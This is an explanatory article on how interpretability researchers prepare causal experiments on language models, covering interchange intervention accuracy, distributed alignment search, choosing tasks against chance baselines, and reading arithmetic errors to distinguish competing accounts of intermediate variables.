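# Exploring a model's behaviour before a causal experiment: task choice, error analysis and competing accounts of intermediate variables

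## What a causal experiment on a model tests

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its answers. Anyone with a copy of the network can follow its arithmetic from input to output, but a list of several billion multiplications is not an explanation that a person can use. Researchers therefore propose simpler explanations, such as "it adds the first two numbers, keeps the result, then adds the third". They test an explanation by replacing part of the network's internal state while it runs and checking whether the answer changes as the explanation predicts.

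Before running a causal experiment, researchers have to pick a task, read the model's mistakes, write down competing explanations and decide where in the network to look. How well they do this exploratory work largely determines whether the experiment is worth running, because of what the experiment measures.

### Layers, token positions and the residual stream

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which split their input text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token's position, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. At first, this vector encodes only the token and its position in the text. The model then updates the vectors through a series of layers. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that each layer has an attention component, which takes in the vectors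 at the current and all earlier positions, and an MLP, which takes in only the vector at its own position. Both add their results to the vector at the current position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token that could come next. This description goes back to the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online articles on interpretability, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still builds on it.

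A claim that a model "stores" an intermediate result needs to specify a site, usually one layer at one token position. The site must also be one that could hold the result. With the prompt "1 + 2 + 3 =", no site at the position of the "1" can hold the sum 1 + 2, because the model passes no information from later positions to earlier ones.

### Swapping one intermediate result

A high-level causal model is a small program, written as variables and rules, that someone proposes as a description of how the network solves a task. The stock example is addition. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and never makes a mistake. Wu, in *A Little Guide to Causal Abstraction*, writes the proposed program as a short function that amounts to this:

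    x = a + b
    answer = x + c

Here x is an intermediate variable because the program computes it from the input and uses it to produce the answer. An account consists of the program and a claim about where the network holds x, such as layer 10 at the token for b.

Correct answers alone cannot confirm this account, because a network that first adds b and c, or that adds all three numbers at once, gives the same outputs. These networks differ only in their intermediate steps, so the researcher has to intervene there. The standard tool is the interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. It needs two inputs, a base on which the model runs and a source from which the researcher takes an internal state. Let the base be (1, 2, 3), with the answer 6, and the source (2, 4, 7), with the answer 13.

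1. Run the network on the source and record the state at the site where x is supposed to be.
2. Run the network on the base. At that site, overwrite the state with the recorded one, and let the rest of the run continue from there.
3. Make the same change in the program. The source gives x = 2 + 4 = 6, the base still gives c = 3, and the program's answer becomes 9.

If the network also outputs 9, the account has passed one test. The correct answer to neither input is 9. The network would output 6 if the swap had no effect, and 13 if the swap made it compute the source's answer. An output of 7 would fit a site that holds only a, because 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. The inputs have to be chosen so that different accounts predict different outputs. With (2, 4, 3) as the source, a site that held a + b and a site that held the finished sum would both produce 9.

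A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab uses the same example with (1, 3, 5) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, so the answer should change from 9 to 14. Under the post's definition, the site is a match only if the network and the program agree in this way on all inputs.

In practice they rarely do, and researchers report a proportion instead:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the network gives the output that the program predicts}}{\text{swaps tried}}$$

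This measure is called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Geiger, Wu and colleagues proposed it in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2022). They defined it over every ordered pair of inputs, since using A as the base and B as the source is a different experiment from the reverse. Realistic tasks have far too many pairs to test, so researchers sample them. Ordinary accuracy is a special case of IIA. If the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA measures whether the network and the program agree on normal inputs, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). The measure is still used, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) defines it in the same way.

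### A network that is always right and fails six swaps

The 2022 paper that proposed IIA also contains a network small enough to check by hand. The task is logical AND: the answer is True if both inputs, p and q, are True. The program has two intermediate variables, which merely pass the inputs along: V1 is p, V2 is q, and the answer is V1 AND V2. The network has two hidden units, H1 and H2, and the account places V1 at H1 and V2 at H2. With True as 1 and False as 0, the network computes

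- H1 = 0.45p + 0.05q
- H2 = 0.05p + 0.50q
- output = H1 + H2 − 1

and answers True when the output is above zero. On the four possible inputs the output is 0.05 for (True, True), −0.50 for (True, False), −0.45 for (False, True) and −1 for (False, False). Every answer is correct.

Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs of base and source, and swapping either of the two variables gives 32 experiments. In one of them, the base is (False, True), the source is (True, False), and the first variable is swapped. The program then has True from the source and True from the base, so the predicted output is True. The network has H1 = 0.45 from the source and H2 = 0.50 from the base, which gives an output of −0.05, meaning False.

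There are four swaps of the first variable for which the program predicts True. The network's outputs on them are:

| | Base (True, True), H2 = 0.55 | Base (False, True), H2 = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Source (True, True), H1 = 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Source (True, False), H1 = 0.45 | 0 | −0.05 |

Only one of the four sums is above zero, so three swaps fail. The program and the network both give False on the other twelve pairs. Swapping the second variable produces the same four sums and three more failures. In total, 26 of the 32 swaps succeed, which is the 81.25% that Geiger and colleagues report.

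The failures occur because each hidden unit carries a small trace of the input that belongs to the other unit. When both inputs are True, the two traces of 0.05 raise the total from 0.95 to 1.05, just over the threshold of 1. A swap can remove one or both traces, and the total then no longer exceeds the threshold. Four of the six failures land exactly on zero, so the IIA depends on the rule that zero counts as False. Under the opposite rule it would be 93.75%, still not a pass. One update with the paper's own training method, which changes no parameter by more than about 0.05, raises the IIA to 100% without changing any of the four answers. The account therefore fits the updated network but not the original, even though both give the same answers.

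The failing swaps count against the account, even though each one puts the two hidden units into a combination that no real input produces. According to the account, H1 contains only the first input, which is false. The network still solves the task correctly, so the failures don't matter to someone who only wants correct ANDs.

### When the variable is there but not in one neuron

A swap can also fail when the program is right but the researcher looked in the wrong place. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with another AND network. Its hidden layer treats the two inputs as a point in the plane and rotates it by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit mixes both inputs. The output is the sum of the two units minus 1.8, and every answer is again correct.

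When a researcher swaps the first hidden unit, with (False, True) as the base and (True, True) as the source, the program predicts True. The network adds 0.60 from the source to 0.94 from the base and subtracts 1.8, which gives −0.26, or False. The swap fails because the variable is spread over two neurons. If the researcher first rotates the hidden state back by 20 degrees, its two coordinates are exactly the two inputs. Swapping the first coordinate and then undoing the rotation gives the predicted answer on this pair and all the others.

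Researchers don't know the right rotation for a real model in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS), the method of the 2023 paper, learns it. The researcher chooses a site, a variable and the number of dimensions to swap. DAS then adjusts a rotation of the vector at that site by gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, until swapping those dimensions changes the network's output as the program predicts. The network's weights stay fixed. The result is a linear subspace of the site (a set of directions in the vector) that behaves like the variable. A later version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) used it on Alpaca, a language model.

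DAS removes much of the tedious work of searching by hand, but it still needs an account, written as a program, because it trains on that program's predictions.

### What someone has to supply first

An interchange intervention, with or without DAS, can only test the accounts that researchers have specified, and a high score for one of them does not rule out an account they haven't considered.

In the 2023 DAS paper, for example, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, where the two sentences differ in a single word. Their program had one intermediate variable, whether the one word entails the other (as "dog" entails "mammal"), and DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 100%. They then found that this subspace could be divided further, into one part for each word. It represented the two words separately, and the model had not yet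 computed the relation between them. Swapping both words also swaps their relation, so the first test could not distinguish a representation of the words from a representation of the relation.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a tiny network that computes XOR (True when exactly one input is True). They counted 56 logical formulas for it at the depth they allowed and tested two. Both reached perfect IIA, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how far the result carries over to large language models. They also note that there is no systematic way to choose which candidate algorithms to test. Whatever the network's size, people test the few they come up with.

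The score also depends on the inputs. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2-small, an early language model with 12 layers, on a logic puzzle with three conditions. The answer is True if the first two conditions both hold, or if the third does. The model got 99.7% of test cases right. The researchers then tested a deliberately crude account, that a site in layer 7, ahead of the final position, already held the answer, and got an IIA of about 0.78. That is well above chance but well short of a pass, and the number alone doesn't show what to change.

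Sorting the inputs by which swaps worked showed that the swaps succeeded among inputs where the first two conditions did not both hold. On those inputs the answer is the same as the third condition, so a state that tracks only the third condition cannot be told apart from one that tracks the whole answer. A researcher who had sampled only such inputs would have reported a near-perfect score for a wrong account. Li and colleagues also excluded every input that the model got wrong before they began, because a failed swap on a problem the model cannot solve could be due to either the model's error or a wrong explanation.

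The experimenter also has to choose where in the model to look. A model with 32 layers that reads a 20-token prompt has 640 combinations of layer and position, and there are more options if parts of a vector or several sites at once are included. The Stanford AI Lab post calls the set of possible matches "astronomically large" and lists the need to pick among them as a clear limitation of the method. Testing every match is rarely possible, so the experimenter has to narrow the options beforehand.

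### Exploration and understanding

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has supervised more than 20 papers, divides a research project into four stages in *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025): ideation (choosing a problem), exploration, understanding and distillation (writing up the result). The middle two are the most relevant to the work that comes before a causal experiment. During exploration, the researcher tries to gain information by running many quick experiments and plotting the data in different ways, often without yet knowing which question to ask. Understanding starts once the researcher has hypotheses specific enough to write down and some idea of what evidence would count for or against them. Nanda's example of a starting point for exploration is "What changes in an LLM during chat fine-tuning?" His example of a hypothesis is that chat models store a summary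 of the user's prompt at the marker that ends the user's turn, which someone could test with a swap.

In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda writes that junior researchers often get stuck early because they believe they are in the understanding stage when they are still exploring. They think they ought to have a clear hypothesis and an obvious next step, and feel bad when they have neither. He says this is normal and that the solution is to have a set of standard ways to learn about the problem. He presents this as personal experience, without data to back it. But it is consistent with the methods described above, which all start from an account, so a beginner who learns the field through them could easily conclude that research must start from one too.

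Nanda also expects researchers to return to exploration when a result makes no sense, and Wu's guide describes a loop of forming a hypothesis, running the swaps and proposing a new hypothesis based on the results. This is a sensible way to find an account, as long as researchers don't also count the data that suggested the account as a test of it.

The researcher first chooses a task that the model can do, reads the errors it still makes, and writes down rival accounts of what it computes. The researcher then searches for sites where the variables in those accounts might be, and chooses inputs and swaps for which the accounts predict different answers. Before running the test, the researcher fixes the account, the data and the pass mark.

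## Choosing a task the model can do

A project starts by measuring the model's accuracy on the task, which doesn't require looking inside the network. An account of how a model solves a task applies only if the model can solve it. If the model picks between two answers regardless of which is right, its choices come from something other than the program the account describes.

The causal experiment may not reveal this mistake. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compares DAS and other methods on 29 grammar tasks. Each task consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one place and need different next words. For example, "The guard behind the managers" needs "is", and "The guards behind the managers" needs "are". In one task, the correct next word is "make" after "What the young man did was" and "for" after "What the young man ate was". Pythia-14m, a language model with 14 million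 parameters, got 50% of these right, which is chance level. Yet DAS got its highest score for that model on this task, 7.89 on a logarithmic scale where 0 means that the swap has no effect.

Replacing the whole state, rather than the one direction that DAS swaps, scored 2.43. So the model responded somewhat to the changed word, but DAS pushed the answer much further than the source input's full state did. Arora and colleagues also found that DAS has an effect even in an untrained network. A strong result from a swap therefore doesn't remove the need to check first that the model can do the task.

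### What guessing would score

Suppose a model answers 200 two-option items and gets 116 right, or 58%. Guessing would get 100 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1. The model's z-score, the number of standard deviations above that average, is (116 − 100) / 7.1 ≈ 2.3. Guessing would do at least this well about once in 70 attempts.

Researchers rarely test only one prompt wording. If they try 20 wordings on a model that is guessing, and the attempts are independent, there is about a one in four chance that at least one reaches 116. It is better to choose the wording on one set of items and measure accuracy on another.

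The guessing level is the highest score that any simple rule reaches, which can be more than half, so the researcher has to work out the scores of several rules. If the correct answer is "Yes" on 120 of the 200 items, a model that always answers "Yes" gets 60% and beats the model above. If the correct option comes first on 110 items, always picking the first option gets 55%, and the model's 116 correct answers are less than one standard deviation above that.

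Paired sentences can detect many of these rules at once. In CausalGym, both sentences of a pair contain the same distracting noun ("managers" in the example above) but need different verbs. A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun gets exactly one of the two right, as does a model that follows any other rule that ignores the word that differs between them.

The guessing level also depends on whether the model has to choose among the options. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, scored models in two ways. Greedy scoring takes the model's highest-scoring token from its whole vocabulary, while ranked-choice scoring takes the highest-scoring token among the listed answers. On 50 questions with four options each, GPT-2 Small got 6% under greedy scoring and 30% under ranked choice. The greedy score fell below the 25% expected from guessing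 because, on at least 12 questions, the model's top token was not one of the options. The ranked-choice score is 15 correct answers, where guessing would give 12 or 13, so it is no evidence of ability.

The gap can also go in the other direction. One of MIB's tasks, indirect object identification, gives the model a sentence about two people, such as Nick and John, that breaks off after "Nick offered a nail to". The right continuation is "John". Llama-3.1 8B, the largest model tested, got 71% under greedy scoring and 100% when it had to choose between the two names. Greedy scoring counts a continuation such as "the" or "a" as an error, even though it is good English here.

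### How many correct answers are luck

A model that does better than guessing may still be guessing most of the time. Assume, as a simplification, that on each item the model either knows the answer or guesses at random. If it knows K of 200 two-option items, it gets those right plus half of the rest:

$$K + \tfrac{1}{2}(200 - K) = 116 \quad\Rightarrow\quad K = 32$$

The model can solve 32 items and answers the other 168 at random, getting 84 of them right. So 84 of its 116 correct answers, or 72%, are correct by chance. A model that gets 180 right (90%) can solve 160 items and answers the other 40 at random, so only 20 of its 180 correct answers are correct by chance.

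Above-chance accuracy is therefore only a minimum requirement. Keeping only the items the model got right does not help much, because the lucky guesses stay in. The problem is worse for an interchange intervention, which needs two inputs. If both come from the 116 correct items, only about 8% of pairs contain no lucky guesses, since (32/116)² ≈ 0.08. Even a perfect account of how the model handles the 32 items would then score little better than chance. At 90% accuracy, 79% of pairs contain no lucky guesses.

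More options leave less room for luck. The same calculation for 116 correct answers out of 200 gives:

| Chance of guessing right | Items known | Lucky answers | Lucky share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 32 | 84 | 72% |
| 1 in 4 | 88 | 28 | 24% |
| 1 in 10 | 107 | 9 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 115 | 1 | 1% |

The last row is roughly the situation when the model has to fill in a blank with any word it likes. An accuracy of 58% on such a task is much better news than 58% on yes-or-no questions. (Adding options can also make the items harder, so accuracy may not stay at 58%.)

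Another way to remove lucky answers is to ask each question again in a different form, such as with the options reversed, and keep only the items the model gets right both times. Repeating the identical prompt doesn't help, because under greedy scoring the model returns the same token. If the model's guesses in the two versions are independent, 42 of the original 84 lucky items remain, alongside the 32 known ones. With four versions, about 10 remain. A model that always picks the first option gets exactly one of the two orders right, so the first reversal removes all its lucky answers.

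With real models, the division between items is less clear. A model may partly know an answer, or follow a shortcut that works on most items, and the calculation counts the shortcut as knowledge. The check is still useful because it takes a minute and shows when a respectable z-score depends on a few dozen items.

### What published suites kept and dropped

Mueller and colleagues chose MIB's tasks to cover different kinds of reasoning, levels of difficulty and answer formats. Interpretability researchers had already studied two of them heavily, the names task and two-digit arithmetic. The other two were new to the field or nearly so: questions about the colour of an object where the prompt itself states the colour, and ARC, a set of school science questions in an easy and a harder version. Their rule for pairing models with tasks is that the model should generally do the task well, and also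 do well on the altered inputs that serve as sources for the swaps. These are the accuracies under greedy scoring, without examples in the prompt:

| Model | Names | Colour questions | Addition | Subtraction | Science, easy | Science, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 71% | 92% | 96% | 88% | 93% | 79% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 83% | 100% | 65% | 43% | 79% | 59% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99% | 100% | 37% | 29% | 73% | 58% |
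| GPT-2 Small | 92% | 6% | 0% | 10% | 3% | 3% |

Mueller and colleagues compared methods for finding the parts of a network that matter for a task. In that comparison, they used GPT-2 Small only for the names task, Qwen only for the names task and the colour questions, and only Llama for the harder science questions. They were more lenient when comparing methods for locating a single variable, where they included Gemma on addition (the variable is the carried digit) despite its accuracy of 65%.

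CausalGym, the earlier suite, selected tasks based on their sentences rather than on whether the models could do them. Arora and colleagues started from 33 sets of test sentences from SyntaxGym, an existing collection. They dropped two from which they could not make pairs of grammatical sentences, merged six into three, and added one of their own. They ran all 29 resulting tasks on Pythia models of nine sizes. Average accuracy rose from 62% for the smallest model to 89% for the one with 6.9 billion parameters. The detailed results grey out every task on which a model scored below 60%, but the averages include these tasks. For pythia-14m, 15 of the 29 tasks fall below that threshold, and nearly half of its average DAS score comes from these tasks, which it can barely do or can't do at all. Including them is defensible when comparing methods, since every method is tested on the same tasks,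 but someone who wants to explain how pythia-14m handles grammar would have to leave those 15 out.

MIB's tests for locating variables exclude every example where the model is wrong on the base input or on any of the altered inputs used. Li and colleagues used the same filter on their logic puzzle, where it removed almost no examples because the model made hardly any mistakes. Gemma's accuracy on addition is 65%, so the filter would keep about 42% of pairs if errors on the two inputs were independent.

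Filtering also biases the sample of pairs. If a model gets most sums with a carry wrong, the filter removes them, and the researcher tests an account of carrying on sums that hardly involve it. The IIA may then be high, but it applies only to the kinds of sums the model gets right.

The filter also discards evidence, because two accounts can agree on every correct answer and still predict different mistakes. A model that fails to carry gives 81 for 27 + 64, while one that misreads a digit usually gives a different wrong answer. Mueller and colleagues mention explaining failures as a possible extension of their benchmark. A sensible compromise is to run the swaps on the items that pass the filter, keep the full set with the model's actual answers for error analysis, and report how many items the filter removed.

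### Templates, answers and wording

Most of these tasks use templates, which are sentences with slots. For the names task, Mueller and colleagues filled 43 templates from lists of 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places, and kept the training and test sets from sharing any of these. Arora and colleagues used templates because the SyntaxGym sets had fewer than 50 items each, too few to train a method like DAS and test it on separate data. Their templates produced 400 training and 100 test examples per task.

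Templates also keep words at matching positions, so it is clear where to put a state from the source input in the base input. This is harder with natural text. For the colour questions, Mueller and colleagues built nine kinds of altered prompt, including some that change the object or the colour. The science questions had no common template, so they could change only the order of the answers and their labels, which gave four kinds. The advantage of natural text is that people care about it. A mechanism found in one rigid sentence frame may not operate anywhere else. Using several templates partly addresses this problem and takes little effort. MIB, for example, has six wordings for each sum.

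A good task also lets the researcher change one factor and leave the rest alone, which is easy to get wrong. For the prompt "The sum of 27 and 64 is:", one of MIB's altered inputs replaces 27 with 24 and is labelled "different ones digit". But this also removes the carry, because 7 + 4 carries a one and 4 + 4 does not. Replacing 27 with 28 would change the ones digit and keep the carry.

Single-token answers are easier to study because the model produces them at one known position. Bau Lab's *Week 3*, course notes from Northeastern University, advises researchers to convert free-form tasks to single-token ones where they can. Instead of asking a model to explain why a sentence is a pun, they can ask it to complete "This is a pun because the word ___ has two meanings". Whether an answer is a single token depends on the model. Llama and GPT-2 represent a number like 91 as one token, while Gemma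 and Qwen split it into digits, so Mueller and colleagues left Gemma and Qwen out of one of their two comparisons on arithmetic.

Multiple-choice questions guarantee a one-token answer, but they also require the model to match the answer to its letter. Weak models may fail at this even when they know the content. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC*, an account of a competition on evaluating models early in training, reports that rewriting MMLU, a set of exam questions, as fill-in-the-blank items was enough to recover informative learning curves.

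The wording has to suit the model's training, too. Bau (2026), in *Neural Mechanics Week 3*, asks for the capital of Vermont in three ways: as an unfinished sentence, as the last entry in a list that begins "New York: Albany; Montana: Helena", and as a direct request. The first two suit a base model, which has only learned to continue text. An instruction-tuned model has also been trained to answer requests, so it can handle the third, but it may open with a polite phrase instead of giving the answer as its first token. Instruction tuning may also have changed the mechanism, which is a reason to avoid such a model when studying arithmetic but to use one when studying how chat assistants behave.

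Examples in the prompt raise accuracy in many models, but Mueller and colleagues leave them out because learning from examples is itself a behaviour that is hard to separate from the task. The Northeastern notes are more favourable to including examples, since a researcher can compare the model's states with and without them. For a first causal test, a prompt without examples is simpler if the model can do the task without them.

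Finally, the task should be hard enough that the model makes some errors. At 99% accuracy on 200 items there are two errors to read, and at 90% there are 20. It helps if the task can be made gradually harder, for example by adding digits to a sum or words between a subject and its verb. MIB includes versions of the colour questions with two to ten options. *Creating the Puns 205 Dataset* sorts 205 fill-in-the-blank jokes into tiers by how ambiguous they are to language models.

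### Picking a concept in the Northeastern course

In the course run by Bau Lab, an interpretability group, each team studies how a model represents a concept from outside computer science, such as legal precedent or politeness. A team has about three members: a PhD student from another field, one from machine learning and someone from the lab. According to Bau Lab's *Week 0*, teams begin with two or three candidate concepts. They write a one- or two-page pitch and present it in five minutes. The class then discusses whether the question is feasible, interesting, novel, ethical and relevant, using the FINER checklist from clinical research. In their first discussion, the teams consider, among other questions, when the model gets the concept wrong.

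Bau Lab's *Finding a Good Research Question* divides the feasibility check into three steps. A team first checks that a frontier model such as ChatGPT or Claude shows the behaviour reliably. It then looks for the smallest open model that still shows it, because small models are quicker to experiment on. Finally, it spends a few hours using simple tools to look for "signs of life", meaning any internal pattern that seems to track the concept. In the spring 2026 schedule (Bau Lab, 2026), teams pitch in week 1, show first explorations in week 2, and present their accuracy results and choice of model in week 3.

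The advice to take the smallest model that shows a behaviour needs some care, because that model will often be the one closest to chance, where most of the correct answers may be luck. Mueller and colleagues add that GPT-2 Small may rely on different mechanisms from larger models trained on more data. It is safer to choose the smallest model that gets around 90% right than the smallest one that beats chance. The course's order also means that some teams will spend a week looking for early positive results in a model before measuring its accuracy.

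### Signs of a bad choice

Perfect accuracy is also a warning sign. Gemma and Qwen got all 50 colour questions right, which makes filtering unnecessary but leaves the researcher no errors to learn from. A perfect score on 50 questions also doesn't rule out a meaningful error rate, because a model with a true error rate of 6% would get them all right about once in 22 attempts. The remedy is to use a harder version of the task or a larger set of items.

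A more serious sign is accuracy that collapses when the prompt changes in a way that shouldn't matter. Mueller and colleagues replaced the answer labels A to D with the digits 1 to 4, and separately with random letters such as E, Z, F and L:

| Task and model | Labels A–D | Labels 1–4 | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions, Llama | 92% | 94% | 90% |
| Colour questions, Gemma | 100% | 98% | 70% |
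| Colour questions, Qwen | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Easy science, Llama | 93% | 91% | 86% |
| Easy science, Gemma | 79% | 78% | 57% |
| Easy science, Qwen | 73% | 66% | 26% |

When the four options are labelled with random letters, Qwen does about as well on the easy science questions as random guessing. It evidently links answers to familiar labels in a way that fails on unfamiliar ones. A researcher who tested only the labels A to D could correctly describe what Qwen does with those labels, but not how it answers multiple-choice questions in general.

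The colour questions in the same experiment are supposed to need no outside knowledge, since the prompt says, for example, "Salmon meat is pink" before asking for the colour. But when the altered prompt made a false statement, such as "A banana is pink", Llama's accuracy was between 70% and 72%. When the statement was true, it was at least 90%, whatever else had changed. Apparently Llama sometimes answers from what it has learned about the object instead of from the prompt. Gemma and Qwen, which are much smaller, stayed above 90% on the false statements. So the task isolates reading from knowledge in Qwen but not in Llama, and a researcher can find this out only by running the altered prompts on the model being studied.

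The last sign is that one surface feature predicts the correct answers. The researcher can check this without running the model, by trying to predict the answer from sentence length alone, then from the first word alone, and so on. If any of these predictions is nearly as accurate as the model, the items need rebuilding. Bau Lab gives a pair of sentences for studying politeness as a bad example: "Thank you so much for your help! I really appreciate it." against "Whatever." The two differ in length, mood and content as well as politeness. The suggested improvement is "Thanks for your help." against "Got it, bye." These are closer in length, but a model that only looked for the word "thanks" would still score 100% on such pairs. The set also needs rude sentences that contain the word, such as "Thanks for nothing."

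## Reading the errors

A model's wrong answers can separate accounts that its right answers can't.

The researcher varies one factor of the input at a time, such as the number of digits or the presence of a carry, and tabulates accuracy at each level. They also record each wrong answer the model gave, because marking answers only as right or wrong loses most of the information. Then they ask which procedure would produce that answer on that input. With only 100 items per level, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 points, so a gap of 5 points between two levels may be noise.

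### Some wrong answers to 147 + 255

The right answer is 402. Here are four wrong ones, each with a procedure that would produce it:

| Answer | Procedure |
|---|---|
| 302 | Carries from the ones to the tens, but misses the carry from the tens to the hundreds |
| 392 | Misses the carry from the ones |
| 429 | Swaps two digits of 147 and adds 174 + 255 |
| 403 | Adds the two values approximately and lands slightly off |

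A single wrong answer rarely shows what caused it. A model that answers 392 to 147 + 255 may have dropped the carry from the units column, or it may have misread the 4 as a 3, since 137 + 255 is 392. Errors across many sums can distinguish the two explanations, because a model that drops carries makes this mistake only on sums with a carry, while a model that misreads digits should make it on other sums too.

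*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) uses this sum to introduce a more specific account. Language models write numbers from left to right, so they must produce the hundreds digit before they have computed the rest. According to the account, the model looks only one column ahead. If the tens digits add up to 8 or less, it predicts no carry, and if they add up to 10 or more, it predicts a carry. A total of 9 leaves the carry dependent on the ones column, which the model does not use, so it guesses. In 147 + 255 the tens digits are 4 and 5, and a wrong guess gives 302.

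To test this, they wrote five sets of 100 sums:

| Example | Tens digits add up to | Carry into the hundreds | One-column lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 | 5 | No | Right |
| 236 + 125 | 5 | No, the carry stops at the tens | Right |
| 252 + 163 | 11 | Yes, from the tens | Right |
| 246 + 155 | 9 | Yes, from the ones | Guess |
| 256 + 142 | 9 | No | Guess |

The last row helps rule out a simpler explanation, that the models tend to drop carries. A model that did this would get 256 + 142 right, because there is no carry to drop, and would fail on 252 + 163. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B did the opposite, struggling with the hundreds digit in the last two sets and doing well on the other three. For 256 + 142, the account also predicts that a model will wrongly answer 498, adding a carry that should not be there.

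Baeumel and colleagues also predict how often the first digit should be right. Two digits can add up to any of 19 totals, from 0 to 18, and the model has to guess on one of them, so they expect 18.5/19, or 97.4%. Without an example in the prompt, Gemma got 97.1% and Mistral 94.6%. But the prediction wrongly treats the 19 totals as equally common. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, the total on which the model has to guess. With random digits, it would guess on 10% of sums and get half of those wrong, for an accuracy of 95%. Mistral is close to that, but Gemma makes too few errors for a model that gets only half its guesses right. The five sets are better evidence for the account than the overall rate is.

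*AI-rithmetic* (2026) allows the coin to be biased. Its statistical model applies to "close carries", the columns where it is a close call whether there is a carry, which make up about 20% of columns. It assumes that the language model gets every other column right and errs at each close carry with the same probability p, regardless of what happened before. With this one parameter, the statistical model often reproduces where the errors fall, though several language models err less at the last close carry than it predicts. The statistical model also explains failures on long sums without a separate cause. A 75-digit sum has about 15 close carries, so a language model with p = 5% would get 46% of such sums fully right.

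A digit that is one too low suggests a missed carry, and one that is one too high suggests an invented carry, though a mistake in adding the column can also leave the digit off by one. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) separates carry errors from column errors with a probe, a simple statistical model trained to read a quantity from a network's internal states. An error counts as a carry error if the probe still finds the right column sum. The internal states for carry errors lie close to the boundary between neighbouring digits, while those for the remaining errors are more widely scattered.

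Error signatures don't necessarily transfer between tasks. *Close enough?* (2026) examined multiplication in two small Qwen3.5 models. When the models got the tens digit wrong, they usually still got its parity right. Wrong digits were 12.7 times more likely to be an even distance from the correct digit than an odd one. If the wrong digits were random, odd distances would be slightly more common, since five of the nine possible wrong digits are an odd distance away. A carry that is off by one changes the digit's parity, so it can't explain most of these errors.

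### From scattered errors to digits

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from errors of this kind. The paper tests Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000. Most of the wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. In the paper's example, 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, the model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834.

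This counts against an account in which the model adds values approximately, as someone might add lengths by eye. Such a model should miss by 1 or 2 far more often than by 200. (GPT-4o, which they tested on sums of 15 or 20 numbers, as the paper gives both figures, also missed mostly by multiples of 10.)

They also asked Llama which of two numbers is larger, using pairs that differ in only one digit, such as 121 and 171:

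| Digit that differs | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 4,232 | 259 | 5.8% |
| Tens | 4,351 | 140 | 3.1% |
| Hundreds | 4,054 | 356 | 8.1% |

A model that compared values would do best on the last row, where the numbers are at least 100 apart, but Llama did worst there. Levy and Geva describe the errors as spread about equally over the digits, although one rate is more than twice another. Neither an equal spread nor the actual one fits a comparison by value.

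The errors suggested what to look for inside the network. The researchers trained probes that place each digit on a circle, like the hours on a ten-hour clock face. On numbers left out of training, the probes recovered all the digits 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the first few layers. A probe for the whole value at once succeeded less than 1% of the time.

They then moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should add 5 to it modulo 10, turning 375 into 325, for example. With this edit in place, they had Llama compute "375 + 0". Over all numbers up to 999, the model gave the exact intended answer 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and came close to it about half the time. Editing the value along a straight line instead worked less than 1% of the time. So the network uses the digits that the probes read, at least in part,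 but the low rate of exact answers means it may also use other representations, as the authors acknowledge.

More than one account fits the error pattern. The answer 823 could come from a misread digit, as Levy and Geva describe it, or from a wrong carry. The ones column of the example adds up to 23, so a model that carries 1 instead of 2 also gets 823. The answer 633 is harder to explain as a wrong carry, because dropping the carry into the hundreds gives 733. The scattered errors rule out approximate addition by value, but distinguishing a misread digit from a wrong carry would need a further test, such as the five sets of sums above.

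### Shortcuts that change during training

A model's errors and the reasons for them can also change over time. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer on 17-line programs. Each line except the last sets a letter equal to a digit or to another letter, and the last line asks for the value of one letter. If a program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q, and the last line asks for z, the model has to follow three assignments to reach the answer, 8. These chains are one to four assignments long, and the other assignments are distractions.

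| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | About 12% | Answers with some digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | About 56% | Often answers with the digit on line 1 or line 2 |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | Rises to over 99.9% | Follows the chain |

Two tables show that the model's accuracy of 56% doesn't mean it is halfway to following chains. When Wu and colleagues sorted the programs by the line that holds the answer, the model got over 90% right if that was line 1 and about 65% if it was line 2. When they sorted by the length of the chain, the model did better on longer chains. A model that follows assignments one by one should do worse on those, because it has more chances to go wrong. The model did better because the method used to generate the programs tends to put the starting digit of a long chain in the first lines.

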